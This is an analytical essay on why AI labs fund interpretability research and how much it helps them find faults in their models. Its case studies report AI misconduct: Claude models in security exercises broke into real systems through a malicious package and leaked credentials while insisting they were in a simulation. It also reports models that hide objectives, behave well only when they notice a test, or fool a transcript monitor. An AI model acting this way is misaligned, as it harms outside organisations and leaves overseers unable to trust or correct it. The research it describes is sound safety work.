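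All of this assumes that someone can estimate the probability of success. Nelson argued in 2006 that researchers often cannot imagine the path a technology will take, let alone give it a probability. When the chemist Wallace Carothers began the work at Du Pont that led to nylon, he had no practical product in mind. During the Second World War, American officials pursued five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb because they could not tell which would work. The one that supplied the first bombs had looked relatively unpromising. Arrow likewise recommended starting with a wide variety of projects and dropping the weaker ones as evidence comes in.

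The break-even figures show what a lab's leaders would need to believe for the option to be worth its price, but they are not evidence that anyone at a lab did the calculation. Companies in the 1950s rarely made such calculations. Nelson's 1959 survey describes interviews with research officials at 200 companies, few of which relied heavily on formulas to set their budgets.

### What each motive predicts

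Each explanation implies something about what a lab should publish, and about what should make it spend more or less.

| Motive | Publication | What should change spending | Most distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better internal tools | Keeps methods private when they give an advantage | How often the tools help engineers find or fix faults | Drops work that engineers do not use |
| Option on future sales | Keeps the most valuable methods private | The likely size and chance of a payoff | Stops if early results are poor |
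| Absorptive capacity | Publishes enough to remain part of the research community | The pace of progress elsewhere | Follows outside advances even before it has a use for them |
| Hiring | Publishes generously, under the researchers' names | Competition for scientists | Cuts back when scientists become easy to hire |
| Reputation | Favours results that outsiders can understand | Attention from regulators and the public | Neglects useful work that nobody outside will see |
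| Mission | Shares what could make any lab's models safer | How dangerous the leaders think AI is becoming | Keeps paying without a commercial return, and welcomes use by rivals |

Generous publication is weak evidence for any single motive. A lab would publish generously if it wanted to attract researchers, build its reputation or serve its mission, and would publish a fair amount if it wanted to get better at absorbing outside research. The research a lab withholds would be more informative, but outsiders seldom learn of it. Even when they do, the lab might have kept a method private to stay ahead of competitors, or because its leaders think the method would help others build dangerous models faster.

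Years of funding without a payoff are consistent with the mission motive, but also with treating the research as an option that has a small chance of a very large return. The two motives should lead to different decisions after bad news. A lab that sees the research as an option will stop when the chance of a payoff becomes too small, while a lab that fears misaligned AI will look for another way to reduce the danger. Either lab would abandon a failing technique, so that decision is little evidence of its motive. If a lab closed the whole team while its leaders still described the danger as growing, that would be strong evidence against the mission motive, unless they moved the money to safety work they considered more promising.

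Interpretability work on a lab's newest models could also be motivated by either safety or profit. Engineers want tools for the models they are about to release, and those are also the models most likely to be dangerous. At Anthropic, revenue, research budgets and model capabilities have all grown together, so research spending that increases in response to danger will also appear to track revenue. Cases where safety and profit conflict can help distinguish the two motives, such as when a chip shortage forces executives to choose between a product and the interpretability team.

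## What reasons do the labs' leaders give, and do they have the power to act on them?

Anthropic's leaders have argued since at least 2023 that interpretability may be the only way to tell whether an advanced AI model is safe or just behaves well in tests. They can act on that belief because the company's seven founders hold most of the ordinary shareholder votes. One of the founders, Chris Olah, has spent most of his career on interpretability. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI have no comparable position. But interpretability has cost Anthropic little compared with its other spending, so the funding is only weak evidence of how strongly the founders believe in it.

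### The 2023 argument

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it planned for several possibilities. If the problem is easy, catastrophic failures are unlikely whatever Anthropic does. If it is close to impossible, the company's role is to gather evidence of that and warn others. Anthropic expected its research to matter most in the cases between these extremes, and it called mechanistic interpretability its best bet for the harder of those cases.

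The argument for interpretability in particular is that it may help distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. Both could pass every test, even when testers deliberately tempt them to misbehave. Anthropic wrote that telling the two cases apart seemed nearly impossible with other approaches and "merely very difficult with interpretability".

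Anthropic hoped to eventually audit a model the way a programmer reviews code, and called the project a "big, risky bet". It also said it would change direction if other work looked more promising, so a later move away from reverse engineering would be consistent with the mission motive.

*Core Views* did not treat profit as a sign of bad faith. In it, Anthropic counted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as safety research. Some safety researchers then doubted that it was, because it made models more valuable. Anthropic put interpretability in a different category, alongside research meant to find the weaknesses in methods such as RLHF. A company that cared only about near-term revenue could have funded RLHF without funding interpretability.

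### Amodei's race between understanding and capability

In April 2025 Amodei made a more urgent case in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that looking for deceit by questioning a model is like trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

Amodei wanted something closer to a medical scan. A developer would scan a new model for a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, and for weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards. The developer would then adjust the model's training and scan it again, much as a doctor orders a second MRI to see whether a drug is working. In a footnote, Amodei warned developers against training a model directly on the scan results, because the scan would then no longer be an independent check. A model might, for example, learn to produce clean scans while keeping its faults.

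Anthropic was far from being able to do this. It had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean the researchers had found about 3% of them.

He saw the research as urgent because powerful AI might arrive before interpretability was reliable. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems worked.

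Amodei proposed speeding up interpretability research and giving it more time. He wanted companies, universities and independent researchers to put more people on the problem. He also argued that export controls on chips could give the United States a lead of one or two years over China, and that American labs could use part of that lead to let interpretability catch up. He was sceptical that companies would slow down for safety's sake, given how much money AI could make. By September 2026, however, he was calling for a slowdown himself, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

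In the 2025 essay, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic wanted by 2027 to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". That is at least three years earlier than the period in his own bet. The goal may be easier than the full scan he described, since a method could detect most problems and still miss the hardest ones. It may also have been a stretch target.

Amodei also made a commercial argument. Besides the legal demand for explanations, he cited high-stakes settings where customers avoid AI because they cannot be sure how it will behave. He used the prospect of this business to push rivals to invest more in interpretability. A company that cared only about the commercial advantage would have had little reason to warn its rivals, which supports the mission motive. The warning also supports the option-value explanation, because it would have had no force if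 nobody expected interpretability to have commercial value.

### Where the 2027 goal stands

Even if the deadline is the end of 2027, Anthropic had only about 13 months left in early December 2026. On 3 December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now focused more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One new priority is monitoring models for misalignment they do not put into words. This may bring the goal closer, because a monitor can detect a problem without anyone understanding its whole mechanism.

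The task is also getting harder. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also described a growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, after it happens. Such investigations are useful, but the scan Amodei described was supposed to find these tendencies in advance.

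Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company relies partly on direct assessment of its current models and partly on indirect evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, and a review of how it trained the current models. Anthropic would need the indirect evidence less if interpretability could already detect most problems reliably. The company acknowledges that some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than it expects. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

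It is also unclear how anyone would show that Anthropic had met the goal. Amodei described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. If researchers planted 20 faults and found 15, their detection rate would be 75%. Nobody knows how many faults arise naturally in training, so nobody can calculate the detection rate for those. Anthropic could eventually do very well on planted faults and still not know whether it detects most real ones. On the public evidence so far, it has not reached the goal.

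### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said

OpenAI made its strongest commitment to interpretability in July 2023, as part of its Superalignment plan. In later papers, it justifies the work as a way to find and repair faults in models, as Anthropic does, but in more restrained language.

In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out well. AGI means AI that can do most of what people can. The team chooses problems on which interpretability researchers have an advantage over other safety researchers. Like Anthropic's founders, they justify the work by its effect on safety.

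Smith and his colleagues speak for a research team, however, and the team's reasons for doing the work may differ from DeepMind's reasons for funding it. Their post is therefore poor evidence of how strongly DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, would defend their budget. OpenAI's technical papers are equally poor evidence of what Sam Altman would do. Either of them could value interpretability highly without writing an essay about it.

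### How a conviction becomes a budget line

A belief affects spending when the people who hold it decide who gets staff and chips. At Anthropic, Olah and his co-founders made the decision to fund interpretability, so he did not have to persuade an executive outside the group that it was worth trying.

Anthropic's legal structure makes it hard for outside investors to reverse a decision to fund interpretability research. Because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives the directors legal grounds to spend money on safety but does not require them to fund interpretability.

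Anthropic's outside investors cannot replace its management to save money on research, because they cannot elect even one director against the founders' wishes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. Shareholders elect the other directors, but a single special share carries 50.1% of the vote, and a company whose only initial members are the seven founders holds that share.

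The Trust might not protect interpretability research if the founders lost interest in the research. Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees vote with them, and thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Anthropic also publishes a yearly account of its progress. The first of five goals in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is that the technical problems of AI safety are solved. The Trust adds a commentary, but the company writes the assessment itself.

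Anthropic created the founders' special share for the share sale in November 2026, so it cannot explain the early funding of interpretability research. Before that, the founders ran a private company and raised money from investors who knew what kind of company it was. The share makes it easier to keep funding the research now that anyone can buy Anthropic stock.

DeepMind's interpretability researchers are much further from the top of their company than Anthropic's are. They form a subteam of a safety group in a laboratory that Alphabet owns. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of Alphabet's votes, so founders control Alphabet as well as Anthropic, but neither Page nor Brin is an interpretability researcher. Alphabet's profits probably protect the team better than any rule does, since a few dozen salaries make no visible difference to its accounts. A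 manager who needed those researchers elsewhere could still move them without asking the board.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) says Anthropic's legal duty matters more than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation or Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". That is fair for Google, because a motto isn't legally binding, but less clear for OpenAI. OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, and the foundation appoints its board.

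OpenAI's history suggests that formal protections can fail. When the company promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its compute, it was controlled by a nonprofit board, and Sutskever, a co-founder, was a member. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Sutskever lost his seat. He and Leike resigned the following May amid reports that their team had never received the promised chips. Sutskever's position resembled Olah's in some ways, but Olah's fellow executives share his priorities more than Sutskever's did. Agreement among Anthropic's founders may therefore have protected interpretability there more than the company's legal structure has.

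### What did Anthropic's leaders give up?

Executives lose little by saying they care about safety, so their sacrifices are better evidence that they do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He had given examples a month earlier in reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin. According to Mowshowitz's summary, they include delaying the release of Mythos, filtering biology questions very strictly, refusing to sell to companies based in China, backing a California AI safety law, and contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported that on 30 November Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

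These choices suggest that Anthropic's leaders will make sacrifices for safety in general, which makes it more believable that they fund interpretability for the same reason, although none of the sacrifices was for interpretability itself. But the record is mixed. Calvin's own list included $500 billion in computing deals and a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility and called the computing deals ordinary business. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's choices involved sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

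Interpretability is inexpensive by comparison. The earlier estimate of $190 million a year is about 0.6% of Anthropic's annualized revenue for the first half of 2026. If the company is worth about $1 trillion, 5% of its stock is worth $50 billion, enough to pay for the interpretability team for more than 250 years.

The early years are a better test. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), and it kept its interpretability researchers while superposition was blocking their progress. They had no deployed model to monitor and no customers to impress. Even then, the team probably used only a small part of the company's money. The founders mainly gave up the chance to have some very able people, including a fellow founder, work on something that would earn money sooner.

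Amodei also advises against training models on the results of scans. Such training might quickly make a commercial model look better behaved, so a developer that refuses to do it gives up that advantage to keep a warning system it can trust. This fits the mission motive, although a careful engineer with no fear of catastrophe might make the same choice. Advice in an essay also does not establish what Anthropic does in practice.

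### Can a mixed motive be sincere?

The leaders' statements also work as marketing. *The Urgency of Interpretability* told readers that Anthropic's interpretability team was hiring. In it, Amodei argued that it was too early to require scans, but he favoured a law making companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. Such a law would suit a lab with an unusually large interpretability team.

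Amodei acknowledges this overlap, and in his November 2026 essay he described good publicity as part of the plan. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If the theory is right, Anthropic would seek publicity for its safety work whether it was sincere or cynical, so the publicity is not evidence of either.

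When Anthropic posted *Core Views* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people worried about AI risk, one reader asked why the company was releasing Claude to the public at all, and suggested that it should say so if the purpose was to fund safety research. Anthropic argued that useful safety research needs the largest models. Those models are expensive, so the company can defend almost any profitable decision as a way to pay for safety research.

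Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. This criticism may apply most strongly to people at Anthropic who are sincere about safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race while its chief executive warns about it. Karpf objects to trusting the industry to regulate itself, whatever its leaders believe.

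Some of the harshest critics are safety researchers. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. They fear that it is speeding up the development of dangerous AI. Someone can share that fear and still think that Anthropic's interpretability research is good and that its motives for funding it are honest.

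Anthropic's leaders change their emphasis for different audiences. Mowshowitz finds that the share-offering document plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, although Nolan notes that it warns investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that talked about safety purely to attract investors would probably have emphasized it more in that document. But lawyers may be responsible for the cautious wording, so it is weak evidence either way.

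The founders had mixed motives from the beginning. Former employees told Nolan that the group left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders neither took safety seriously enough nor deserved to control such powerful technology, but some added that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei played a part. People can want both a safer model and a more valuable company, so the useful question is whether Anthropic would have paid for interpretability research without the business benefits. It probably would have in 2021, when the founders chose the work even though those benefits were remote. It is less certain that it would pay for a team several times larger without them, now that it has customers, public shareholders and models that its own engineers need to debug.

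## Does it help labs find and fix faults in their own models?

Interpretability has helped labs find faults in their models, but it has more often helped explain known faults. In most of the best-known cases, simpler methods produced much of the result. None of these cases clearly shows a lab fixing a released model because its interpretability researchers found the fault first. The research may still pay for itself at a company of Anthropic's current size, because one serious fault in a widely used model could cost more than the whole team.

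Engineers can also look for faults by questioning a model, changing its prompts, searching its training data or reading its chain of thought. As a debugging tool, interpretability is valuable only for what it adds to these methods.

### A fault planted on purpose

The exercise Amodei described, in which teams searched a model for a planted fault, comes from an Anthropic experiment. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit mistakes in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They started with invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained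 the model to act on 47 of the preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages, as a customer can. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also used unusual prompts and searched the training data. The result is therefore good evidence for giving auditors access to weights and training data, but much weaker evidence for interpretability in particular.

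A rerun in May 2026 separated the tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave the same model to AI agents instead of human teams and varied what each agent could use. Their new tool, the natural language autoencoder, pairs two copies of a language model. One translates a list of activations, h, into text, and the other has to rebuild the list from that text alone, giving ĥ. Training reduces the average of

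‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt list. A text that leaves out something important should lead to a poor reconstruction.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool but no access to training data worked out the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had sparse autoencoders. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give agents with the tool about a 75% chance of at least one success, compared with roughly 25% at most for agents without it. The developer would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

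A plain text search could work as well as the new tool. The invented Oxford documents were in the pretraining data, the large body of text a model learns from first. Agents that could search only that data often typed in "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the new tool didn't improve their results. Agents with all the training data did worse because they expected the cause to be in the later stages of training and searched there. The new tool raised their success rate. A lab has its own training data, so its engineers would rarely be as restricted as the agents that had none. Anthropic answers that the data responsible for a real fault might be extremely rare, or that no particular data might be responsible.

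The researchers also had help that a real auditor would lack. They read activations from a layer near the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the tool on a later layer, its explanations mentioned individual quirks but not reward models. The tool mainly helped agents connect a quirk they had found, such as chocolate in an omelette, to the motive behind it. It did not help them find many more quirks.

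### Did Claude behave well because it noticed the test?

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented scenarios where it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. It never did. But in more than 80% of the scenarios, its output included a remark that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use.

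Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers tried to separate the two explanations. They collected 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to tests or unreality. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, researchers recorded the activations on a sentence saying the AI was being tested and on another saying it was talking with a user, then subtracted one from the other. They then weakened each direction while the model worked through the scenarios.

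| Test | Unaltered model mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, unaltered | Misbehaviour, direction weakened | Misbehaviour, older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage tasks | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Weakening any direction in a model's activations might make it behave worse, so the researchers also weakened ten random features by the same amount. None of these changes caused misbehaviour in the 100 scenarios. Noticing tests therefore seems to explain part of Sonnet 4.5's good record, but probably not most of it, since the model still did better than Sonnet 4 when its awareness of tests was weakened. But the directions may have represented ethical behaviour as well as awareness of tests, although their labels and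 prompts did not suggest it. Or the interference may have made the model reason less carefully, since in one example it deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind admires this study but doesn't credit ambitious interpretability for it. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he pointed out that subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another had been enough. This slightly understates what the sparse autoencoder contributed. Researchers used it to find which features had grown stronger on these scenarios during training, including one for "fake or suspicious content". In longer automated audits, weakening that feature was one of two changes that increased several kinds of bad behaviour, and the other came from a pair of prompts. Nanda's team found that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody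 had thought of, but do worse than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

Either way, the researchers needed access to the activations. Someone testing only the outputs could have made the scenarios more realistic, but would have struggled to tell whether the model still suspected a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tried to measure such unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. When they had Claude rewrite eleven tests to look more like real use, signs of suspicion in the activations fell or stayed the same on every test, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. On a coding test in which the model could do damage, it never voiced suspicion, but Anthropic found signs of it in the activations 16% of the time, compared with less than 1% in conversations with real users.

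Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test might give similar results for much less money. The researchers acknowledge this, but prefer to use the activations because the model could answer dishonestly, or could realize only when questioned that it had been in a test. Their method also missed cases in a test involving blackmail, where it detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 positions from each long answer.

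The Sonnet 4.5 study led Anthropic to interpret its own test scores more cautiously, which helps it decide whether to release a model, but the study has not led to a fix. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

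### A bad character learned from bad advice

Training a model on a narrow subject can damage its behaviour well outside that subject. Researchers had found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after further training, or fine-tuning, on code with security holes. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, reports the same effect from 6,000 examples of bad advice on a single subject. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

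To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers compared its features on 44 test questions before and after the training. They took the 1,000 features that had strengthened most, out of 2.1 million in their sparse autoencoder. They then strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that did most to cause misaligned answers. The one with the largest effect, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment.

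Outside researchers have since found much the same thing in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature made models that had behaved well give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and weakening such features brought misaligned models back almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the features' origins and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

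The best repair in OpenAI's study required no interpretability. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 200 harmless examples, which removed the misalignment. Engineers could also have guessed part of the explanation for such misalignment by reading the chain of thought of OpenAI's reasoning models. After training that rewarded bad advice, these models sometimes wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" character.

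Wang and colleagues report that the feature did sometimes reveal that a training procedure was causing misalignment before their ordinary test did. A lab that trains many versions of a model could use such a warning to stop a bad run sooner. But the researchers deliberately induced the faults in these models, mostly with synthetic data. When they used realistic coding tasks that rewarded cheating, the models showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Data written by people produced broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

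### Tracing a fault to the training data

Removing bad examples before training is better than repairing the model afterwards. In *Persona Vectors*, a study with Anthropic researchers, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for such examples by comparing activations. They had a model answer questions under instructions either to show or to avoid a character trait, such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions gave a direction for the trait.

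They then scored each training example by how much further its answer lay along that direction than the answer the model would have given by itself. Training a model on high-scoring data tended to strengthen the trait. The scores caught some harmful examples that another AI model missed when asked to read the data and pick out bad examples, so the two methods are probably best used together. The experiments used two small open models, not Claude.

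Anthropic traced a fault in one of its own models while developing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the model's activations into text, they found references to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched to it. In one conversation, the user's mention of vodka did not seem to explain the switch to Russian, because references to Russian appeared before the word "vodka" and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne".

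This led them to suspect that someone had translated foreign prompts into English for the training data and left the answers in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them. A short program that compared the language of each prompt with the language of its answer would have found them too, but interpretability gave the researchers the idea to look. This case is the closest of these to an ordinary product repair, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not say that Anthropic removed the data or that doing so fixed the released model.

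Goodfire has tested repairs more thoroughly. It used models from Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its Olmo models along with their training data and intermediate versions. In part of that data, each prompt has two answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Training on these pairs made Olmo 3 generally more capable, but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred answer leaned towards complying and the rejected one towards refusing.

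Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* describes a related experiment on an older model, OLMo 2 7B, in which researchers acted on such a finding. They used a probe to pick out the suspect pairs, removed them and retrained the model. The harmful behaviour fell by 63%, with no loss of general performance. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the same pairs reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels had been the wrong way round. The probe outperformed both a language model asked to judge the data and a method that estimates each example's influence from the training calculation. It also cost a tenth as much, not counting training the probe. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has an interest in the result, but of these cases, this is the clearest win over simpler methods.

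*Where do LLM values come from* describes how the problem could be noticed without a probe. Tests of Olmo's answers after each stage of training showed the same loss of safety at the stage that used preference pairs. But such tests can only find changes that someone has thought to test for. Goodfire's method also found a change that nobody would have thought to test for. According to Ai2, the training had made Olmo more willing to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

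Removing data may work less well for other faults. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that many behaviours came back even when researchers trained Olmo only on narrow slices of its data, such as coding examples. This is probably because the training shifts the model into acting as an assistant, which brings out behaviour it had already learned. If so, there is no small set of bad examples to remove. The main exception was refusal, which is the behaviour Goodfire repaired.

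### When Claude attacked real systems

The hardest test so far came from four real incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic published an assessment of them in September 2026. Each model was told to break into a mock target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

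In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code that programmers install. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model wrote that it was using a simulated internet. Anthropic accepted this explanation in July, but later decided it had relied too much on what the model said about its own beliefs.

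In the new investigation, Anthropic examined whether the model had good reason to think it was in a simulation, and whether that belief explained its actions. Most of the answer came from methods that anyone with the model and the transcript could use. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the systems were real at only 1% of its actions. The evidence was clear enough to read correctly, but the model had interpreted it in a way that let it continue.

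Researchers then replayed the incident, and just before the model committed to publishing the package, they added signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unmistakable statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, and 40% when given three turns earlier.

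The interpretability results supported the same conclusion, but less firmly. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated (19%), the natural language autoencoder translated the model's activations as a sign that the surroundings were real. Another tool, which compares activations with those that usually come before a given word, found signs of words such as "probably" slightly more often than in a comparison set (11.6% against 8.2%). Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic calls them inconclusive by themselves because the first tool can invent details and the second only scores single words.

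Researchers also looked for signs that the model was making excuses. They found stable ones in 4% of its answers to follow-up questions, where it described its actions as harmless. These signs are ambiguous, because the model was writing out an argument for continuing, and "building a justification for continuing" may only describe that text. Anthropic could have reached its two main conclusions, that its models had reasoned in a biased way and had been reckless, without the interpretability evidence.

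The investigation did not establish why. Newer models do better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that the improvement came from better training environments. It did not come from the diagnosis, because the company had not been closely tracking biased reasoning when it trained the newer models.

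Anthropic uses a language model to monitor transcripts for signs of sabotage and recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because that model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no harm was being done. When researchers hid the chain of thought and left only the messages and actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious, although by then the company had used interpretability in pre-release audits of other models. Reading activations during tests cannot reveal much about a situation the tests don't create, and Anthropic had never run a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since added one.

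### What is an early warning worth?

Responding to the incidents took a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for similar cases, then widened the search to 481 million, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million. It brought in METR for an investigation of at least eight weeks and notified the organisations affected. It also built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains. Finding the fault earlier would have avoided much of this work. Anthropic believes that cutting the test machines off from the internet would have prevented the incidents, and doing that takes far less work than understanding a model's activations.

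The yearly value of interpretability as a debugging tool is roughly

n × m × (L − E)

where n is the number of serious faults a year, m is the share of them that other methods would miss, L is the cost of finding a fault late, and E is the cost of finding it early. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. Suppose a fault forces it to withdraw a model that brings in a third of its revenue, and that the repair takes a week. The lost revenue is $210 million. If the repair would have cost $10 million before release, an early find saves $200 million. If other methods would miss one such fault in four, Anthropic would need about four of them a year to cover the estimated $190 million cost of its interpretability work.

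These figures are only illustrations. Many customers would switch to another Claude model for the week instead of leaving, which would reduce the loss, but the sum leaves out lawsuits, lost trust and harm to outsiders, any of which could be much larger than a week's sales. Given this uncertainty, debugging could plausibly justify the team's cost today.

It could not have justified the team in 2023, when a week without a third of Anthropic's sales would have cost only about $260,000.

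Some of the newer tools need too much compute for routine use. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation it translates, so a passage of 10,000 tokens would need about 5 million tokens of explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate longer passages, and audits often involve much longer ones. Probes and comparisons between prompts need far less compute. If those methods turn out to give most of the useful results, a lab that wants only a debugging tool could manage with a few specialists and would have little reason to pay for full reverse engineering. It would still need people who know which comparisons to make and how they can go wrong.

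### Who benefits, the customer or the public?

Many of the faults matter for both safety and sales. In the language-switching example, the user's message was about suicide, so a reply in the wrong language was bad service and possibly dangerous. A model that flatters people or cheats on coding tasks annoys customers and worries safety researchers, who fear that a more capable model would mislead its developers in the same way.

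Another problem in Opus 4.6 looks like an ordinary product fault, but the researchers had to rule out deliberate deception. They gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement. Customers who rely on such tools need to know when a model ignores them. The activations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. References to deception appeared only when it reported 491, not before, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead anyone. A second method, which traces how features influence an answer, supported their account of the calculation.

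The work on test awareness is much less useful to customers. Customers don't choose a model because its developer knows how it would behave if it did not suspect a test, and a company would not sell the version that deletes evidence. A lab that wanted interpretability only to improve its products would have little reason to start with this work, so Anthropic's work on it is modest evidence for the mission motive.

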